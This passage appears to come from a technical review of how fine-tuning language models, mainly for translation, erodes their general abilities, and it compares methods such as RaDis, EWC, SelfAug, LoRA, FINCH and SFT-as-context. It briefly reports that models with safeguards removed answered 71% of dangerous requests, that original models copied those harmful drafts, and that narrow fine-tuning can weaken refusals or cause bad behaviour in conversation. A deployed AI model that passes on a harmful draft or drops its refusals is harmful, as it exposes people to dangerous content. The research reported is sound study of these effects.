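| With the model's explanations (RaDis) | 85.4 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 88.3 | 97% |

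RaDis matched ordinary fine-tuning on translation and kept nearly all of the models' general ability. Wu and colleagues' figure of "up to 92.50%" is for Llama 2, and the same calculation gives 91.5% for Mistral and 96.8% for Qwen.

Training on the model's own translations preserved general ability equally well but improved translation much less. Wu and colleagues think this is because the model is trained to give two different answers to the same request, the human translation and its own. An explanation comes after the translation, so it doesn't give the model a second, conflicting translation to learn.

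The explanations helped even when another model wrote them. Mistral translated slightly better with explanations from Llama 3 70B than with its own. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 77.4% with Llama's explanations, 80.3% with its own and 6.1% with none. Much of the collapse may therefore have come from training the model to stop after one translated sentence, which any longer text would counteract. Adding explanations to a quarter of the examples prevented most of the damage to instruction following and safety, but preserving maths ability took more.

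RaDis requires no general data, but the model must write an explanation for every training example, and the longer examples make training slower. The finished model is also likely to explain its translations, so a translation service would have to remove the explanations or pay for text its customers did not request. Wu and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models and trained them with LoRA.

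A model can also write the requests. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) gave Llama 3 70B Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with something a user might ask. They collected 100,000 requests this way, hoping these would resemble those Meta had used in training. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote three answers to every request. All three models then rated all 900,000 answers, and the researchers kept the best one for each request.

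One study trained Llama on a mixture of 83% general data and 17% medical questions. When the general data came from a new dataset, Llama's average score on four general tests was 39.2, compared with 39.0 before training. When it came from one of eight public datasets instead, the average fell to between 35.9 and 38.8. The largest losses were in maths, where one public dataset lowered the score from 23.3 to 15.4.

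Most of the benefit remained without the resource-intensive selection process. When Ding and Wang had Llama write one answer to each request and kept every answer, the average was 38.8, equal to that of the best public dataset. However, they report no result for training on medical data alone, so it is unclear how much forgetting there was to prevent. Their very low learning rate may have limited forgetting in every run. They also claim better performance on the specialised task but give no medical scores.

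### Penalising changes to the model

Instead of adding data, a developer can add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{task}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

$L_{task}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task. $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight *i* and $\theta_{0,i}$ is its original value, so the squared difference grows as the weight moves in either direction. $F_i$, an estimate of the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions on old tasks are to that weight. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

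If training moves two weights by 0.01 each, and *F* is 100 for one and 1 for the other, the penalties are 0.005λ and 0.00005λ. The penalty for moving the less important weight is therefore a hundredth as large. Estimating *F* requires examples of the old tasks or a good substitute. The developer also has to store two extra numbers for every weight, its original value and its importance, which uses a lot of memory for a large model.

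A penalty that treats every weight as equally important needs no old data, but it is less reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on Qwen3-4B. When the model learned facts about invented authors, the penalty reduced the average drop on general tests from 9.6 points to 5.4 without lowering accuracy on the new facts. When the model learned to write in Galician, the penalty increased the drop from 14.3 points to 18.6. The researchers tried only one penalty strength, and a stronger penalty might have worked better.

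A penalty can also apply to the model's predictions instead of its weights. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAug*, use the fact that a language model predicts the next token at every position in a prompt, not only in its answer. Their method compares these predictions with the original model's:

$$L = L_{SFT} + \alpha\,KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and the KL divergence covers only the prompt tokens. Because the penalty doesn't apply to the answer, the model can still learn a new way of responding. The penalty needs no extra data, but the original model must also process every training prompt.

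Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using retrieved documents. With ordinary LoRA training, its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 71.9 to 48.8. With SelfAug it was 62.1, so the penalty prevented a little over half of the loss. The score on the new task also rose from 8.8 to 10.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score on MMLU, a knowledge test, hardly changed in either case. SelfAug reduced the fall in IFEval scores for models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, although the 72B model still lost about 21 points.

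The same comparison provides information missing from Ding and Wang's results. A similar method, in which the model writes general requests and answers, raised the IFEval score to 58.0 but lowered the score on the new task from 8.8 to 6.2. Self-generated general data can therefore reduce performance on the new task, at least with some mixtures.

SelfAug might not work as well for translation, where Scholz and colleagues' KL penalty did little to prevent forgetting. Huang and colleagues' prompts contained long documents, which may exercise more of the model's general behaviour than a short German sentence does.

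### Training fewer weights with LoRA

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and learns an addition to it, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, *B* is 4,096 × 32 and *A* is 32 × 4,096, so together they contain 262,144 trained values, about 1.6% as many. *BA* can still change every weight in *W*, but each row of the change must be a weighted sum of the 32 rows of *A*.

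LoRA needs no general data and uses less memory than full fine-tuning. Removing *BA*, the update it adds to the original weights, restores the original model exactly. A company could use the update for translation and turn it off for everything else, but this wouldn't help with a request that needs both translation and general skills.

LoRA's protection of earlier abilities is less certain when its added weights are turned on. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and maths. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of earlier abilities, and the LoRA model scored 0.617 at rank 256. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on code, the scores were 0.414 for full fine-tuning and 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64. After SFT on maths, LoRA had almost no advantage,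 with scores of 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA. Raising the rank generally increased forgetting.

The LoRA models also tended to learn less about the new subject, so they may have forgotten less partly because they had changed less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this by comparing models that fit the new task equally well. LoRA still forgot less, so weaker learning cannot be the whole explanation. But with large learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. These runs often added "intruder dimensions", which are strong new patterns in the weights unlike any in the original model.

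Later results are just as mixed. When Huang and colleagues trained on one set of document questions, the IFEval score fell to 45.1 with full fine-tuning and only slightly less, to 48.8, with LoRA. On another set, full fine-tuning cut the coding score from 79.9 to 46.3, while LoRA cut it only to 76.8. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the translation models that lost nearly all their ability to chat had been trained with LoRA at rank 16, so a low rank does not always preserve general ability when the training data is narrow.

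LoRA can also use a penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that estimates which changes would do most harm, much as EWC does, and penalises those changes in the added weights. This reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points compared with LoRA alone. A stronger penalty prevented more forgetting but made the model learn more slowly or learn less. Using a wider range of general data to estimate the harm also helped.

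### Hard examples and the learning rate

Some methods reduce forgetting by giving less weight to tokens or examples that the model assigns a low probability, because these have a high loss and tend to cause large updates. However, the model also assigns a low probability to new information, such as an author's name that was not in its earlier training data. Ignoring low-probability tokens can therefore stop the model from learning the name.

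Prashant and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and adjust the learning rate. Their method, FINCH, takes smaller steps when the loss is high. Their argument starts from the fact that one training step can change the model's predictions on old tasks only by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the gradient, which sets the direction and relative size of the step. They prove, under certain conditions, that the size of the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. The increase in the old-task loss at step *i* is therefore at most

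$$C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, $L_i$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Making the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss keeps this limit the same throughout training. In practice, FINCH uses

$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{base}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}_i + \varepsilon}},\; \eta_{max}\right)$$

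$\bar{L}_i$ is a running average of the loss, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{max}$ is the maximum learning rate, set to 0.00005. If $\eta_{base}$ is 0.00001, the learning rate is about 0.000005 at a loss of 4 and 0.00002 at a loss of 0.25. It reaches the maximum when the loss falls to 0.04.

The proof gives only an upper limit on forgetting, so it does not show that high-loss batches cause more of it. It also assumes plain gradient descent. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a high loss does not necessarily produce a large step. The case for FINCH therefore depends mainly on its experimental results.

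The table compares several methods on Qwen3-4B. The first task was to learn facts about invented authors, tested with multiple-choice questions. The second was to answer in Galician, scored by how often another language model rated the fine-tuned model's answer above the original model's, with ties counting as half. Each "general" column gives the average change, in points, on four tests of general ability.

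| Method | New facts | General | Galician | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 89.0 | −14.3 |
| SFT with a lower learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 77.5 | −0.7 |
| Ignoring surprising tokens (STM) | 53.8 | +0.6 | 81.5 | −1.0 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 90.5 | −13.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 90.0 | −2.4 |

Ignoring surprising tokens prevented forgetting on the first task, but the model learned almost nothing. FINCH learned about as much as ordinary SFT and forgot far less. Across two models and three tasks, losses in general ability total 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH, hence the claim that FINCH reduces forgetting by 93%. In these totals, gains in some settings offset losses in others. Counting only the settings where the average fell, the reduction is 91%.

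After the model learned the new facts, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 points with ordinary SFT. But with FINCH, the model's confidence still became a noticeably worse guide to whether its answers were right.

Prashant and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate throughout training is not enough. The results for new facts support this, with accuracy almost 18 points lower than with ordinary SFT. But when they taught Galician to Llama 3 8B, the model scored 94% with a lower rate, compared with 97% for ordinary SFT, and its general capability fell by 1.8 points instead of 8.5. Gentler settings also worked well for Joshi and colleagues, whose tasks relied more on what the model already knew. Translation between German and English may be more like those tasks, while a language the model barely knows may require larger changes.

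The comparison may also favour FINCH. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary SFT by its score on the new task alone, the practice Joshi and colleagues criticise, and then chose the lower rate to keep general losses under 2 points. A rate between the two might have been a better compromise. The judge for Galician assessed only the quality of the language, not whether the answers were correct.

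FINCH needs no general data and adds almost no computation, but a developer has to find a suitable $\eta_{base}$. It has not yet been tested on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

Training on less data may also help. Liu and colleagues ran one pass of training to measure each example's gradient, then kept the examples with the most typical gradients. They report that models trained on 5% of the data, selected this way, learned more about medicine, law and finance than models trained on the full dataset, with less forgetting. Leaving out the unusual examples could be risky for translation if they contain rare terms a customer needs.

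### Using the specialist's answer as a draft

SFT-as-context, which Tang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, works on models that are already fine-tuned. The fine-tuned model first answers a request. The original model then receives the request, that answer and fixed instructions to use the answer unless it finds a definite error or a broken requirement, and it writes the final response.

Suppose a specialist translates the German notice well but writes the date as 03/05/2027, although the user asked for MM/DD/YYYY. The original model could keep the translation and correct the date. Tang and colleagues tested similar combinations of skills in maths, coding and nutrition, but not in translation. The table gives averages for the models in each field.

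| What the test scored | Original | Fine-tuned | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths problems solved | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Maths answers both correct and in the required format | 21.1 | 15.1 | 30.7 |
| Programming problems solved | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Questions in a conversation (coding models) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replies in the language of the meal description | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

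Overall, SFT-as-context kept 92.0% of the improvement from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability. The second row is the most useful for a developer who wants one system to combine old and new skills. A perfect router, which always chose the better of the original and fine-tuned models' answers, would have reached only 27.2%. SFT-as-context did better because it could combine the fine-tuned model's solution with the original model's ability to follow the format.

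A second attempt at each question does not explain the improvement. The original nutrition model's estimates for the English meal descriptions did not improve when it was given its own answer as a draft. The fine-tuned model still replied in the wrong language almost every time when it was given its own answer.

A specialist can draft answers for a different general model than the one it was fine-tuned from, and that model then writes the final response. In estimating nutrition, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4 and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. When Gemini used Qwen's answers as drafts, its error fell to 14.1. A translation company might similarly pair a small translation model with a commercial chat model.

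The main weakness is that the original model can copy the specialist's faults. Tang and colleagues tested models that other developers had altered to remove their safeguards. The original models gave harmful answers to 17% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones to 71%. When the original models were given the altered models' answers as drafts, their rate rose to 62%. Smaller models also edited drafts less reliably. Some 7B models returned only the final number in maths problems and dropped the formatting the user had requested.

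Every request also requires two answers. Tang and colleagues call the extra computation modest, which is plausible when the specialist writes a long chain of reasoning and the original model writes only a short response. In translation, both answers would be about the same length, so two models of equal size would need roughly twice the computation of one. If the specialist is a LoRA addition to the original model, both steps could use one copy of the main weights.

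### Comparing the methods

A developer with a chat model and only translation data could start with a lower learning rate or FINCH, since neither needs new data. If general scores still fall, the developer could try RaDis, which has the most direct evidence for translation. Good general examples are also worth including when available. Researchers have mostly tested these methods separately, so it is unclear how much more they would help in combination.

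Rows in the table below are comparable only if they have the same source, because models, tasks and measures of forgetting differ between sources. "Without" means the same training without the method. For LoRA, FINCH and the lower learning rate, the numbers come from the test on new facts, and "without" means ordinary SFT.

| Method | Extra data | Extra computation | General ability | Effect on the target task | Source |
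|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% pretraining text | A little pretraining text | Very little | Predicted rise in loss of 0.07 (0.17 without) | Little or none | Bethune and colleagues |
| Public instruction data | General examples | Training on them | 71% kept (24% without) | No loss | Wu and colleagues |
| RaDis | None | Writing explanations and training on them | 97% kept (24% without) | No loss | Wu and colleagues |
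| Self-generated requests | None | 900,000 answers and 2.7 million ratings | Average of 39.2 (39.0 before training) | Not reported | Ding and Wang |
| EWC-style penalty with LoRA | Some general data | Estimating which changes do harm | About 4 points less forgetting | Less or slower learning if strong | *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* |
| SelfAug | None | Original model reads each prompt | IFEval of 62.1 (48.8 without) | 2.2 points better | Huang and colleagues |
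| LoRA | None | Less than full fine-tuning | −7.4 points (−9.6 without) | 1.2 points worse | Prashant and colleagues |
| Lower learning rate | None | None | −1.5 points (−9.6 without) | 17.7 points worse | Prashant and colleagues |
| FINCH | None | Almost none | +0.1 points (−9.6 without) | 0.2 points worse | Prashant and colleagues |
| SFT-as-context | None | A second answer to every request | 94% of the loss recovered | 8% of the gain lost | Tang and colleagues |

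## Does keeping general scores also keep a translator's ability to follow instructions?

Keeping general scores does not reliably keep a translator's ability to follow instructions about a translation, such as "use a formal tone" or "make it shorter". In the most direct test so far, the method that best protected a model's general scores left it almost as bad at following these instructions as ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. Adding examples of such instructions to the training data worked much better, but the model mostly followed only the kinds of instruction in its training data, worded the same way.

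### Early evidence from LLaMA and Falcon

Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) gave the first careful account in *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon base models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to translate between English and German, Russian or Chinese. COMET scores generally rose, but three useful abilities got worse.

One ability the researchers tested was control of formality. German has a formal "you" (*Sie*) and an informal one (*du*), so they put five example translations in the prompt to show the model which to use. LLaMA 7B's accuracy at producing informal German fell from 98.2% to 86.2% after training on only 18,000 translations, while its COMET score for German and English was still improving.

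Technical translation also got worse. Showing a model five examples from the same field normally helps it translate specialist terms, but this helped less after fine-tuning. The losses were small at first, with LLaMA 7B's COMET score for English-to-Russian translations of texts about COVID-19 falling from 83.1 to 82.3.

The third ability was using context from earlier in a document. "Er ist alt" can mean "He is old" or "It is old", depending on whether an earlier sentence mentioned a man or a table. On passages of about ten sentences containing such pronouns, Falcon 40B's accuracy fell from 91% to 85% after fine-tuning. Idioms were an exception. The largest LLaMA model translated them as well as before or better, with less literal translations.

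More training data made the losses worse. COMET gave little warning, because its correlation with formality accuracy was only 0.16.

Mixing ordinary single-language text into the training data prevented much of the damage. Stap and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on 89,000 translations and an equal number of passages from news commentary. Training on translations alone had cut formality accuracy by up to 19.8 points for formal German and 11.0 for informal. With the added text, the losses were 2.5 and 0.7 points. For ambiguous pronouns, a loss of up to 7.3 points when translating from German became a gain of 2.1, and the loss when translating from Russian shrank from as much as 7.5 points to 3.5. Technical translation stopped getting worse, and overall quality was slightly better than with twice as many translations and no added text.

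The researchers tried this on only one model. The added passages also kept whole paragraphs together, so they may have given the model direct practice at using context.

### Eleven ways to prevent the loss

Stap and colleagues' models copied a tone from examples, but people usually tell a chat model what tone they want. Scholz and colleagues tested whether instruction-tuned models still follow such requests after translation training. They compared eleven methods for reducing forgetting, grouped by "anchor", which is what each method uses to limit how much the model changes.

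| Anchor | Methods |
|---|---|
| General data | Data mixing; merging with a model trained on general data; elastic weight consolidation (EWC); EWC-DR, a variant of EWC |
| Predictions on the translation data | A KL penalty; ignoring the most surprising tokens (STM); ignoring tokens the model confidently considers unlikely (CC); giving less weight to tokens where the model is more certain (EAFT) |
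| The original weights | Freezing the bottom layers; LoRA; selective projection decay (SPD), which pulls weights back towards their original values when an update seems to be raising the loss |

EWC penalises changes to weights, but it appears in the first row because it uses general examples to estimate which weights matter.

The researchers began with a screening study on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They trained it to translate into English from Amharic, Arabic or Spanish, with about a million examples for each language, and tried 95 configurations. They measured translation quality and the average score on eight general tests of maths, coding, reading, knowledge and instruction following.

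Standard SFT lowered the general average by 6.3 to 8.1 points. The loss did not depend much on how much translation improved. Fine-tuning on Amharic raised COMET by 25.9 points and lowered the general average by 6.3, while fine-tuning on Spanish raised COMET by only 4.9 points and lowered the average by 7.0. Most of the methods did little better than standard SFT. EWC did best, limiting the loss to 2.5 points or less.

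In the second stage, the researchers applied ten of the methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, slightly adjusting each method's best settings. They dropped EWC-DR because ordinary EWC had worked better. This time they trained on a million examples, translating in both directions between English and either Spanish or Arabic, and tested three kinds of control.

- **Formality.** The prompt asks for a formal or informal translation, and a program looks for phrases that annotators have marked as one or the other. It leaves out translations that contain neither or both.
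- **Grammatical gender.** The prompt asks for the opposite gender to the one the source suggests. A translation passes if it contains none of the words that would be right only for the source's gender.
- **Length.** The prompt asks for more or fewer characters than the source. The score is the share of translations that are longer or shorter, as requested, than the one the same model writes without the instruction.

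### What happened to the Spanish model

In one example, the models had to translate "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?" into formal Spanish. The original Llama wrote "con usted", the formal way to say "with you". After standard SFT it wrote "contigo", which is informal. So did a model trained with EWC, even though the weights to protect had been chosen partly using control examples. The model trained on a mixture that included control examples wrote "con usted".

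The table shows the main results for Spanish. The last column is the average of the three controls.

| Training | COMET | General average | Formality | Gender | Length | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 86.6 | 51.5 | 75.3 | 71.1 |
| Standard SFT | 87.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 | 17.8 | 22.9 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 55.5 | 18.2 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| KL penalty | 86.9 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 17.9 | 22.4 | 32.1 |
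| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 16.4 | 24.0 | 33.2 |
| SPD | 86.8 | 60.2 | 72.0 | 38.5 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Mixing in general examples | 86.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 19.2 | 24.9 | 34.5 |
| Mixing in control and general examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 95.1 | 78.4 | 27.5 | 67.0 |
| The same, with reworded prompts | 87.0 | 60.9 | about 57.5 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 33.7 |

(The last formality score follows from the average and the other two controls.)

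Standard SFT raised COMET by one point and cut the control score by more than half. EWC kept nearly all of the general average but prevented almost none of the loss in control. The general average includes IFEval, the usual test of instruction following. The original model scored 78.7 on IFEval, the EWC model 72.1 and the standard SFT model 53.0. A developer who relied on IFEval would have concluded that EWC had mostly preserved instruction following.

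The formality scores look better than they are, because a model that writes the same translation whichever tone the user requests still averages 50%. If 60% of its translations are formal, for example, it scores 60% when asked for formal language and 40% when asked for informal. After standard SFT the average was 56.1%, so the instruction had very little effect on the translations.

The model also lost most of its ability to lengthen translations on request after standard SFT. When asked for a longer translation, the original model wrote text that averaged 35% longer than the source, while the SFT model's text averaged only 1% longer. The EWC model lengthened its translations slightly more than the SFT model, but its COMET score fell from 87.0 to 74.3 when it did, which suggests that it was adding text without translating accurately.

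Fine-tuning also weakened the model's ability to follow instructions for a language that was not in the translation training. After the model trained on Spanish, its formality score for German fell from 94.0 to 58.8 and its gender score from 57.0 to 9.2. The COMET score for German hardly changed, so ordinary translation tests would not have shown this loss either.

Arabic followed the same pattern. Standard SFT cut the general average from 66.8 to 58.5 and the control average, which covers only gender and length, from 66.8 to 28.9. With EWC, the general average fell only to 66.1, but the control average still fell to 32.7.

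SPD was the best method that used no control examples, although it kept less in Arabic, where its control average was 39.7. Its general average for Spanish understates how well it worked, because most of the loss came from DROP, a reading comprehension test on which its score fell from 61.5 to 27.1. On the other seven tests SPD averaged 64.9, close to EWC's 65.5 and the original model's 67.6. DROP scores varied widely between methods, and mixing in as few as 800 general examples, along with some control examples, restored them. This may mean the models had more trouble with the form of the answers than with reading.

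When Scholz and colleagues mixed about 909,000 general examples into the million translations, the formality score rose only from 56.1 to 59.5. This seems to conflict with Stap and colleagues' success with news text, but Stap's models could copy the tone of five examples. Scholz's models had to understand a request, an ability that may be easier to lose. Scholz and colleagues also used over ten times as many translations.

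### How much do control examples help?

The successful mixture contained only 1,600 control examples, less than 0.2% of the training data, split evenly between formality and gender. The model did not keep its original abilities, even though its average of 67.0 was close to the original 71.1. It became better than the original at controlling formality and gender but stayed very poor at controlling length, for which the mixture had no examples.

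Training the model to control one attribute did not help it control another. After training with gender examples but no formality examples, the model scored 77.9 on gender but only 53.7 on formality. With formality examples alone, it scored 95.5 on formality and 18.0 on gender.

The wording of the examples mattered just as much. The successful mixture used the same prompts as the test, with different sentences. In another run, the training prompts used the wording "Use the formal form of address", while the test prompts still requested a translation "while maintaining a formal tone", and the average fell to 33.7, barely above standard SFT. Users of such a translator would need to know which phrases its developers had chosen.

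Scholz and colleagues attribute the gains partly to memorised prompts, but one result from their Arabic run is an exception. Reworded control examples raised the gender score for German to 37.3, compared with 8.5 after standard SFT. The model had seen German control examples but no ordinary German translations, so the reworded examples may carry over better without a million plain translations to counteract them.

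The layout of the prompts could also explain part of the failure. The plain translation prompts and the test prompts both called the model "a translation assistant" and put the label "Sentence:" before the source, but the reworded examples did not. The model could therefore have learned to follow requests in the new layout while still ignoring anything extra in the old one.

A test prompt that resembled neither layout would help separate these explanations. It would also show whether standard SFT had erased the ability to follow these instructions or only stopped the model from using it with familiar prompts. If formality control worked again with a new layout, a company might be able to recover it without retraining.

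### Why EWC might protect one ability and not the other

Scholz and colleagues found little support for the obvious explanation, that EWC protected the wrong weights because it judged their importance on general examples. When they estimated importance from control examples instead, the control average was 34.8, about the same as before, and the general average fell to 58.1. The two sets of estimates also had nearly the same pattern across the model's layers.

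They hypothesise that translation training keeps pushing on the weights that the controls use, because following an instruction about a translation is part of translating. This training would push only weakly on the weights used for maths or coding, so a penalty could hold those in place.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that moving a weight lowers the translation loss at a steady rate *g*. With EWC's penalty, the weight stops when the two forces balance, at a distance from its original value of

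$$|\Delta\theta| = \frac{g}{\lambda F}$$

where *F* is the estimated importance of the weight and λ is the strength of the penalty. If two weights are equally important but translation training pushes ten times as hard on one of them, that weight moves ten times as far. EWC takes account of how important a weight is to old abilities, but not of how strongly the new task pulls on it.

The hypothesis remains untested because the researchers did not measure how far individual weights moved. Similar patterns across layers could also hide differences between weights within a layer. A direct test would be to identify the weights that matter most for formality and those that matter most for another skill, such as maths, and check whether the formality weights moved further. If the hypothesis is right, restoring the formality weights to their original values should bring back formality control.

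Prompt layout is another possible explanation. The weights behind formality control could be largely intact, but the prompt may no longer trigger their use. Both explanations could be true, since changes to a few weights could stop the prompt from triggering formality control.

### Does the failed KL penalty count against the KL law?

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a law that a model forgets more the further fine-tuning shifts its answers to prompts from the new task, as measured by KL divergence. Penalizing that shift should therefore reduce forgetting, but in the Spanish run the penalty raised the general average only from 55.8 to 57.8 and did not improve the controls.

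Scholz and colleagues blame the fact that the penalty covers only translation prompts. The result would count against the law if the penalty had substantially reduced the KL. But the researchers report no KL values, and the penalised model translated almost exactly as well as the one without a penalty, so the penalty may have been too weak to change much.

Results in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) support that reading. The researchers added a KL penalty to LoRA training on five small writing tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and averaged the results over Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

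| Strength of KL penalty | General ability lost | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

A weak penalty nearly halved the loss without reducing the gain, while a strong one prevented forgetting but also most of the learning. Scholz and colleagues used 0.05, well within this range. But the settings are hard to compare because Riemer and colleagues used only 1,000 examples per task, and a penalty strong enough for a thousand headlines may be too weak for a million translations.

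Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about financial reports, which cut its average on five general tests from 78.0 to 23.6. Penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 left the average at 23.2 and 21.3, and a penalty of 0.1 lowered it to 10.6 and also reduced the score on the financial questions. A stronger penalty therefore does not reliably prevent the drop in general scores. These results do not include the KL either, so they are weaker evidence about the law.

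*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared KL with forgetting across training runs. On one task, a larger KL tended to go with more forgetting, as the law predicts. On another, a larger KL often went with less forgetting on IFEval. Both patterns are tentative because there were only six runs for each combination of model and task.

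The failed penalty alone is weak evidence against the law, but EWC may be harder for the law to explain. The EWC and standard SFT models translated Spanish equally well and lost nearly the same amount of control, but their general averages differed by 9.3 points. If their KL on translation prompts was similar, the law cannot explain the difference in general ability. If EWC's KL was much smaller, the law has trouble explaining why its controls did no better, unless even a small shift is enough to destroy them. Measuring the KL of both models would take little compute and would show which case holds.

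### Evidence from other models

Scholz and colleagues tested only two small Llama 3 models and three languages paired with English. Their control tests for formality and gender cover only translation out of English and exclude Amharic. They also chose their settings in the first stage for translation quality and general ability, so EWC might do somewhat better with settings chosen to protect the controls.

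They did not test reinforcement learning (RL) or other on-policy methods, which often preserve general abilities better than SFT. On-policy training on plain translation requests might also preserve formality control, but rewarding only translation quality would not train the model to keep following requests about tone.

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of finished models, gives some support to the claim that general scores are a poor guide to how well a translator follows instructions. It tested 15 models on 7,344 translation requests with rules about glossaries, file formats, context and tone. A model scores zero on a request if it breaks any strict rule, for example by leaving out a required glossary term.

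Across all 15 models, the ranking on IFEval closely matched the ranking on translation instructions, with a correlation of 0.92. Much of this agreement comes from the very small models, which do badly on both. Among the best eight, the correlation was 0.65, although eight models are too few to measure it precisely. Google's Gemma 4 31B beat the specialised Hy-MT2 7B on IFEval, 93.2 to 86.1, but lost to it on translation instructions, 79.6 to 83.1.

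The same results show that a specialised translator can follow instructions well if its developers train it to. *Hy-MT2* (2026) describes a family of translation models from Tencent that accept instructions in several languages. The largest scored 85.7 on Sun and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 89.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two tied at 91.9 on requests with a single rule, but Gemini led by 84.5 to 75.8 when a request combined several. Tencent also created the benchmark, so it may favour the kinds of request the company had in mind when training Hy-MT2. Tencent says its newer *Hy-MT3* models make substantially fewer instruction-following errors than Hy-MT2.

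Hy-MT2 also seems less dependent on exact wording than Scholz and colleagues' models. Sun and colleagues wrote each request in seven languages while keeping the text and target language the same. On single rules, the largest Hy-MT2 model scored 87% to 93% across the seven languages, and the smallest scored 72% to 84%. Varied training prompts may fix much of this dependence on wording, at least in larger models. But the benchmark does not test length, so it is unclear whether Hy-MT2 could shorten a subtitle on request.

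## Does training on one task improve or change what a model does elsewhere?

Training a model on one task can improve it at others, but much of the gain seems to come from better use of abilities it already had. Harmon and colleagues measured such gains as backward transfer. TranslateGemma 27B got better at translating text in images after training without any images. Training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and some narrow datasets make a model behave badly in ordinary conversation.

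### From maths to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models that developers had trained to reason, mostly about maths. They used four tests of maths, four of reasoning in other areas (science, programming, planning and medicine) and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

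Their Transferability Index compares improvement elsewhere with improvement in maths. For a group *g* of tests, they first average the relative gains:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{model} - R_b^{base}}{R_b^{base}} \qquad TI_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{math}}$$

Here *B_g* is the set of tests in the group and *R_b* is the score on test *b*. If maths scores rise by 100% on average and the other scores by 30%, the index is 30. A negative index means the other scores fell.

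Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) usually had a higher index than those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the models also differed in other ways. Huan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same 47,000 maths problems. SFT used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and RL rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the average scores.

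| Tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues give RL's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but their four scores average 51.0.)

The index is a poor guide to the results on other reasoning tasks. Recalculating it from the published scores gives 86 for SFT and 84 for RL, instead of the reported 68.6 and 79.6. Most of both recalculated figures comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7. RL raised the other three scores by an average of 26%, while SFT lowered them by about 1%. A model can also get a high index by learning little maths. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had an index of 741.5 because its maths scores had barely improved.

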